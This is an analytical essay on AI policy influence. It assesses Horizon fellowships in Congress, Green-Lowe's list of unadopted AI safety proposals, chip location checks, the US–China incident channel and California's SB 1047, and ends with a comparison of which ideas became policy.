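The critics in Politico's article mostly feared that fellows would help the large AI companies. By late 2025, conservatives were complaining that the same donors wanted to hold the industry back. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, argued that public distrust of AI was not organic and pointed to research on groups funded by a small circle of donors.

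The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* applied this kind of argument to Horizon. The article focused on export controls, which many effective altruists support. It also counted nine congressional placements in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. That split doesn't look very partisan, although an organisation seeking to influence chip policy would have good reason to work with both parties.

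The hostility became more official in September 2026, when Pentagon leaders attacked effective altruism by name. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes such attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. The attacks could also make fellows harder to place, since Horizon depends on offices being willing to take them. Yet Horizon's call that summer still listed the Pentagon among its alumni's employers.

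Horizon has built links with conservatives. Harvard University (2026) advertised a three-day workshop on AI policy careers that Horizon ran in August with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. GovAI describes its Washington fellowship as bipartisan. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress by then, so any such programme would have needed Republican contacts even if nobody had criticised it.

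In the online discussion *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, several people who worry about AI make the opposite complaint, that many people at Horizon don't treat human extinction as a serious concern. One believes some fellows are working against efforts to prevent it. They base this on a few conversations, and other people told the original poster they had met fellows who did care. But a source close to Horizon also told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls. If these accounts are right, Horizon is less of a coordinated lobby than the critics in Politico feared, and a donor who wants a particular law is unlikely to get much from it.

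### What fellows have achieved

Horizon's published results are mainly about careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reports that Horizon had placed all of its 50 or more fellows, and that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's 2027 call puts the share who stayed at over 90 per cent.

These figures are high, but Horizon chooses people who want this career and are willing to live on a public salary, so some would have found such a job without help. The figures also include former fellows who now work at think tanks. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said the programme had affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence, and it gave no example of a policy that a fellow had changed.

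A few accounts describe what individual fellows did.

| Host | Fellow's work | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Health department | Helped to run a programme of free Covid tests and masks | Zwetsloot |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | Supported export controls | Horizon's profile of the fellow |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Studied whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks | Horizon's profile of the fellow |
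| Senate Commerce Committee | Worked largely on policy under the CHIPS and Science Act | A committee aide |
| Offices of Heinrich and Rounds | Attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 | Photographs |

The clearest contribution is to the Covid programme, which had nothing to do with AI. The other examples show that fellows worked on important subjects, but not that any particular clause, hearing or decision would have been different without them. The fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee may well have made such a difference, but "supporting export controls" could mean anything from drafting a bill to preparing a briefing.

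It is unclear whether a Horizon fellow in the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, influenced the GAIN AI Act. Banks introduced the bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final one. When the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, the office did not answer. The fellow's presence at the right time passes a hoop test, meaning it meets a necessary condition for influence. But it is only weak evidence, because many Republicans who were hostile to China wanted tighter controls without a fellow suggesting them.

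Horizon also can't easily use the same facts to answer its critics and impress its donors. If hosts direct all the work, a fellow has little room to promote a funder's ideas and the conflict of interest is mild, but the fellow mostly helps an office do better what it already wanted to do. Fellows who regularly brought in new proposals and got them adopted would be much more valuable to someone worried about AI, but they would also make Stretton's objection much stronger.

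### A better test

Comparing offices with and without fellows would be misleading, because a senator who asks for an AI specialist is probably already planning to work on AI. A better comparison would be between offices that got a fellow and offices that tried to get one and failed. Horizon is well placed to make this comparison because most fellows receive several offers, so it should know of many offices whose offers were declined.

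A researcher could then count the AI bills, amendments and hearing questions from both groups before and after the fellow arrived. Specialists could also grade the work without knowing which office produced it, since a higher count doesn't necessarily mean better work. Fellows may still prefer busier or better-run offices, so Horizon could ask any fellow who likes two offers equally to choose between them by lottery.

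The main difficulty is the small number of offices. The Washington Examiner counted 15 congressional placements. If 30 per cent of offices without a fellow introduced an AI bill in a given Congress, fellows would have to raise that share to roughly 75 or 80 per cent for a study with 15 offices in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Several programmes could pool their records to detect a smaller effect. A similar study could measure the effect on careers by comparing the last applicants Horizon accepted with those it narrowly turned down.

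### Speed, and who should pay

Supporters of fellowships argue that a person working inside government can advance an idea faster than a paper can. The chip controls partly support this, but the officials who designed them had much more authority than a fellow, who usually works under legislative aides. And the compute threshold went from a paper to a presidential order in less time than Horizon takes to select, train and match a fellow.

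Researchers can also brief officials without joining the government. In April 2023, five months before he testified to the Senate, Jeff Alstott of RAND told contacts that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, according to Politico. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, it was unfinished. He reached far more offices than one fellow could, but Congress did not adopt licensing.

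A fellow's main advantage is already being in an office when it suddenly needs help. The first fellows had placements in the Senate before ChatGPT made AI urgent, whereas Green-Lowe's organisation began only in June 2023. Carol Weiss found that legislators wondered about a visiting researcher's motives, and they have less reason to wonder about those of someone who works for them every day. Yet having fellows in several of the most important offices did not produce a federal AI safety law in 2023 or later. Fellows probably help offices judge and draft proposals somewhat better, which is useful but unlikely to overcome political opposition.

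Fellowships are also fairly cheap. At 2027 rates, the $1.6 million a year that the Center for AI Policy needed would cover the salaries and benefits of about ten fellows, not counting the cost of selecting and training them. Fellows aren't a direct substitute for the Center, though, because they have to work on the senator's bill, while the Center could campaign for its own.

Stretton's rule would deal with the conflict of interest by keeping AI fellows away from AI policy, the work offices want them for. A less drastic rule would require Horizon to name its large donors, including those who give through donor-advised funds, and each office to disclose which bills its fellow worked on. This would have answered Skaggs's complaint and made it much easier to find out what fellows achieve.

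Public funding would remove more of the problem. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported in October that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, and that Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to rebuild the technical advisory body it lost in 1995. Zwetsloot agrees that government needs its own permanent experts and says that fellowships are too small to fill the gap. Until Congress pays for those experts, an office that turns down a privately funded fellow will often have to rely on lobbyists or on an aide who also covers several other subjects.

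## Proposals that did not become policy

In the same years, researchers also proposed many ideas that governments did not adopt. In 2025, in the fifth post of his series, Green-Lowe listed eleven that he called "orphaned", meaning that nobody was turning them into bills, contracts or letters and taking these to people who could put them into effect. When a reader asked about transparency rules, he said they did not belong on the list because Congress already had bills on them.

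### Eleven orphaned ideas

Green-Lowe took most of the ideas from published work. GovAI had proposed the windfall clause, and LawAI had proposed the antitrust waiver. The Brookings Institution had written about product liability, and Brookings and the legal website Lawfare had written about a crisis hotline. A team led by the AI Objectives Institute had argued for insurance, and Yonadav Shavit had worked out how inspectors might monitor large training runs. For ideas without a cited source, the table gives a well-known early statement of the idea.

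| Proposal | Early statement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | GovAI, 2020 | No leading developer is known to have adopted one |
| Antitrust waiver for safety talks | LawAI, 2021 | Senators sought an exemption in the defence bill; none is law |
| Strict liability | Brookings, 2019 | No federal law in the United States; the EU has extended its product liability rules to software |
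| Visas for AI researchers | CSET, 2019 | No new visa; US immigration policy has become stricter |
| Compulsory insurance | AI Objectives Institute and others, 2025 | Not among the main duties in the California, New York or Illinois laws |
| Public grants for safety research | A $20 million US programme, 2023 | Britain's institute gives grants; no comparable new US programme is known |
| Crisis hotline | Lawfare and Brookings, 2024 | The United States and China agreed on a channel in September and were still developing it in November |
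| Compute monitoring | Shavit, 2023 | Congressional leaders have agreed to put chip location checks in the defence bill |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Open letter from AI researchers, 2015 | No treaty bans them |
| Industry standards | NIST, 2023 | NIST's framework is voluntary, but several laws require companies to publish their own |
| Structured access for outside researchers | Shevlane, 2022 | A few evaluators have access on terms the companies set |

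About a year and a half after the list appeared, only the hotline had been officially adopted, and it was not yet working. The chip checks were close to becoming law. Structured access and industry standards had advanced too, but mostly through the company policies and state laws already described.

The windfall clause is a well-known proposal that did not become policy. A company that adopted one would promise, before it had made a fortune from AI, to give away a rising share of any enormous profits. If the clause took nothing from the first $100 billion of annual profit and 20 per cent of everything above that, a company earning $50 billion would owe nothing and one earning $300 billion would owe $40 billion. The clause was meant to be attractive because the promise costs a company little when it is made. But investors put money into AI companies largely because of the small chance of a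 gigantic return, and the clause would take part of that return.

GovAI's paper suggested a set of brackets, but Green-Lowe complained that nobody had drafted the clause in a form a company could add to its charter. A lawyer could do that in a few weeks, so the missing draft probably explains little about why the proposal was not adopted. OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement in 2019, capping investors' returns and directing any excess to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The GovAI paper had no visible effect, although two of the people who wrote it were influential on other subjects. Carrick Flynn also wrote CSET's export-control recommendations, and Jade Leung later worked at the British institute.

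Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm its model caused even if it had not been careless. It works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Compulsory insurance is meant to cover the shortfall, and an insurer would also have a reason to charge careless developers more. Green-Lowe's organisation favoured the idea but never settled how much cover to require, what a policy could exclude, or what would happen if a single claim bankrupted the insurer. These questions are harder than drafting the law, because insurers usually set prices from past losses and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes.

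The antitrust waiver has at least reached Congress. Competitors who meet to agree on minimum safety standards could be prosecuted for collusion. Green-Lowe reports a general belief that companies do not much fear prosecution, but that the risk gives executives a convenient excuse to refuse. He wanted the Justice Department to sign a letter that removed the excuse. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators instead tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill.

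### The hotline

Late on 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed it the next day in nearly the same words; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both statements. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks before the summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

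The article in Lawfare called for an AI incidents hotline about two years before the agreement, so it could have had an influence, but little else connects the two. Anyone who knows about the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow could have thought of an AI version, and journalists made the comparison at once. The announcement also followed weeks of public calls for stricter AI regulation, which gave both leaders a reason to agree on something. The channel would probably have come at the same time without the article.

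The United States and China agreed to create a hotline, although Green-Lowe knew of no detailed plan for one. This is a difficult case for his view that ideas go unused until somebody drafts them. But he raised good questions in 2025, asking who would staff the line, which incidents would justify using it, what the United States could do if China did not answer, and how operators would recognise a deepfake. Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In November Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A day later the two governments were still developing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A researcher with a careful plan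 for the details might have more influence now than in 2024.

### Location checks on chips

Shavit's 2023 paper proposed that inspectors examine a sample of companies' chips for evidence of a training run that broke agreed rules. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, has the narrower aim of finding out whether exported chips have ended up in China.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. A fast enough reply to a server in Singapore would therefore show that the chip was not in mainland China. A slow reply would not establish where the chip was, because networks add delays of their own.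 The chip also needs a secret key to sign its reply, so that a different chip can't reply in its place.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions, so the claim rests on Foster's word.

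The Chip Security Act had become weaker by the time the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares that version with the original. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted clauses support the main complaints.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
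| Reporting of chips that may have been diverted | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Government study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring those mechanisms, if suitable | Compulsory | Optional, up to two years after the study |

The later version also lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. If the inspections are predictable, a smuggler can move the chips back before the inspector arrives. If the bill became law this month on these terms, basic checks could begin as late as December 2027 and stronger ones in December 2030.

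By July, the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills were likely to be included in the Senate's defence bill, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act's checks will probably become law, though neither chamber has voted on the final text.

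A 2024 report on location verification from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, is a closer precursor to Cotton's bill than Shavit's paper. It explained the timing method about a year before the bill. This is weak evidence that the report influenced the bill, but there is even less evidence that the hotline proposal influenced policy. The report probably made it easier to argue that location verification was feasible.

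Politics explains the bill's progress much better than research does. On the day Scott backed the bill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators from both parties also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described the growing anger at Nvidia as bipartisan.

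In 2025 Congress left another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill after Nvidia protested and the White House reportedly opposed it, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025). Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, said at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it. Banks now sponsors one of the three bills on their way into this year's defence bill. His bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. He had a finished text both times, but by this year Nvidia had become unpopular and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it had less influence and less to lose.

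### Licensing frontier models

Under licensing, a developer would need a regulator's permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Most product rules instead let a company sell without prior approval and face penalties later if it breaks the rules.

Licensing AI had unusually good support in 2023. Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated his proposal in Congress in April. The next month, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators for an agency that could grant and revoke licences. *Frontier AI Regulation* listed licensing among its options in July. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to run a licensing scheme.

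Congress never passed a licensing law. Licensing required new legislation and probably a new agency, and it divided the people who would have had to fight for it, with OpenAI's Sam Altman in favour and Anthropic's Jack Clark against. It would also have made publishing a model's weights difficult, since a regulator can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that a European-style system of approval before release would be disastrous. That September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to take part in federal tests before release, but Congress has not passed that proposal either.

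The model bill from Green-Lowe's organisation came close to licensing, because it proposed an office that could block a release. Congressional staff kept asking which department would run the office. NIST was the obvious candidate, but its employees said it was not a regulator and did not want to enforce anything. Green-Lowe uses this to argue for drafting legislation, since a review of academic papers would not have revealed NIST's reluctance. He is right, and this is the best argument in the post. But the organisation fixed the problem and still found nobody who could get the bill passed.

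### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 got much further. Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an auditor every year and report incidents. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

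Wiener weakened the bill that August, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed state agency and limited lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed it anyway, and Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

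Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law kept the earlier bill's published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and proposed public computing cluster. It dropped the duty to be able to shut a model down and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The Illinois law included the earlier bill's annual audits.

The veto therefore delayed the weaker half of the bill by about a year and removed the stronger half. Wiener's team could reuse text that lawyers and opponents had already scrutinized, and SB 53 may have looked moderate beside its predecessor. This is encouraging for anyone deciding whether to draft a bill that is unlikely to pass, but less so for anyone who thinks the stronger half mattered most.

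### How many ideas a field should draft

A reader replied to Green-Lowe that a field ought to propose far more policies than it drafts into bills, because a few policies probably do most of the good and some that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. Discarding these takes less work before anyone has written a bill. For example, the reader thought that compulsory insurance might encourage recklessness and that visas for foreign researchers might make espionage easier.

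Green-Lowe accepted that five or ten proposals for each draft would be reasonable, but he objected to the share of time spent on proposals, since having an idea should be quick compared with drafting it. If the field publishes eight proposals for every one it drafts, and a proposal takes one month and a draft takes two, 80 per cent of the work goes into proposals. The work would be split evenly only if a draft took eight months.

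The disagreement depends on how long each job takes. Green-Lowe notes that a helpful bill can be three pages long, which suggests that drafting is quick and would leave most of the time for proposals. But his experience with NIST suggests that the consultations around such a bill are slow. He also says no organisation compares the proposals, picks the best few and carries them forward. The reader knew of none either, although the pipeline needs one if it is to filter ideas.

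The reader, who is not a policy professional, called only three of the eleven ideas clearly good and important: the antitrust waiver, the hotline and compute monitoring. Officials in Washington have since taken up the same three. This may be a coincidence, or all three may face less opposition than compulsory insurance does.

### Adopted and unadopted ideas compared

The next table compares some of the adopted ideas with some that failed.

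| Idea | Did a draft exist? | Did a powerful official want it? | Who would bear the cost? | Was there a legal power to use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopted** | | | | |
| Chip controls, 2022 | Inside government | Yes, the White House | Nvidia and its Chinese customers | Yes |
| US compute threshold | Yes, partly from RAND | Yes, the White House | A few developers, slightly | Yes |
| UK institute | No public draft known | Yes, the Prime Minister | Taxpayers | None needed |
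| Seoul commitments | Yes, METR's proposal | Yes, British ministers | Companies, on their own terms | None needed |
| US–China channel | No detailed public plan known | Yes, Trump and Bessent | Almost nobody | None needed |
| **Not adopted** | | | | |
| Windfall clause | Brackets but no contract | No | Investors in AI | None needed |
| Federal licensing | Yes, in several forms | Two senators | Developers | No |
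| SB 1047 | Yes, a full bill | The legislature, but not the governor | Developers | No |
| Compulsory insurance | No settled terms | None known | Developers | No |

Green-Lowe most wants researchers to produce draft texts, but having one was a poor predictor of whether a proposal became policy. SB 1047 had a draft text and failed, while the US–China channel succeeded without a public plan. Autonomous weapons are still not banned, although Argentina, the Philippines and a dozen or so other members of the UN's conventional weapons treaty submitted a draft protocol on them in 2023. Green-Lowe mistakenly thought no country had written a treaty to ban them.

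Support from someone with the authority to act could explain every case in the table. This explanation is partly circular, because a policy can't be adopted unless someone in authority agrees to it. It is informative only where the support came early, as it did for the chip controls, which Biden's team wanted before the CSET researchers took up their posts.

The legal column is more useful for choosing what to work on, since it can be filled in beforehand. All five adopted ideas either used a power the government already had or needed none. Licensing, insurance and SB 1047 all needed new legislation. The windfall clause shows that a proposal can fail even if it needs no legislation, when the people who must agree to it would also have to pay for it. The chip controls show that a policy can be adopted over a large company's objections, although in that case officials cared more about China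 than about Nvidia's revenue.

The rule about legal powers already has exceptions that are not in the table. California, New York and Illinois have passed new laws, and Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act over an industry group's objections. Its passage would count in Green-Lowe's favour, since his organisation endorsed the bill. Ideas that need no legislation also tend to be weaker or easier to reverse, so a researcher who worked only on those might achieve less overall, even though more of their proposals would become policy.

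With nine hand-picked cases and four explanations, almost any pattern could be an accident. The cases also can't show how often strategy research succeeds. Defenders of the field usually cite five ideas, chosen because governments or companies had adopted them, while Green-Lowe, an advocate, chose eleven because nobody was promoting them. Combining the two lists and counting the hotline as a sixth success would give a rate of 6 in 16, or about 38 per cent, but that rate would depend on how the ideas were chosen. Many other proposals may be missing from the count. The Trump administration received 10,068 comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, and if one in ten contained a separate proposal, they would add about a thousand ideas.

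A fair estimate would start with every recommendation that GovAI, CSET and similar groups published between, say, 2019 and 2022. One person, without knowing the outcomes, would decide which were specific enough to count, and a second would check what had happened to each after five years. A few research assistants could do this in several months.
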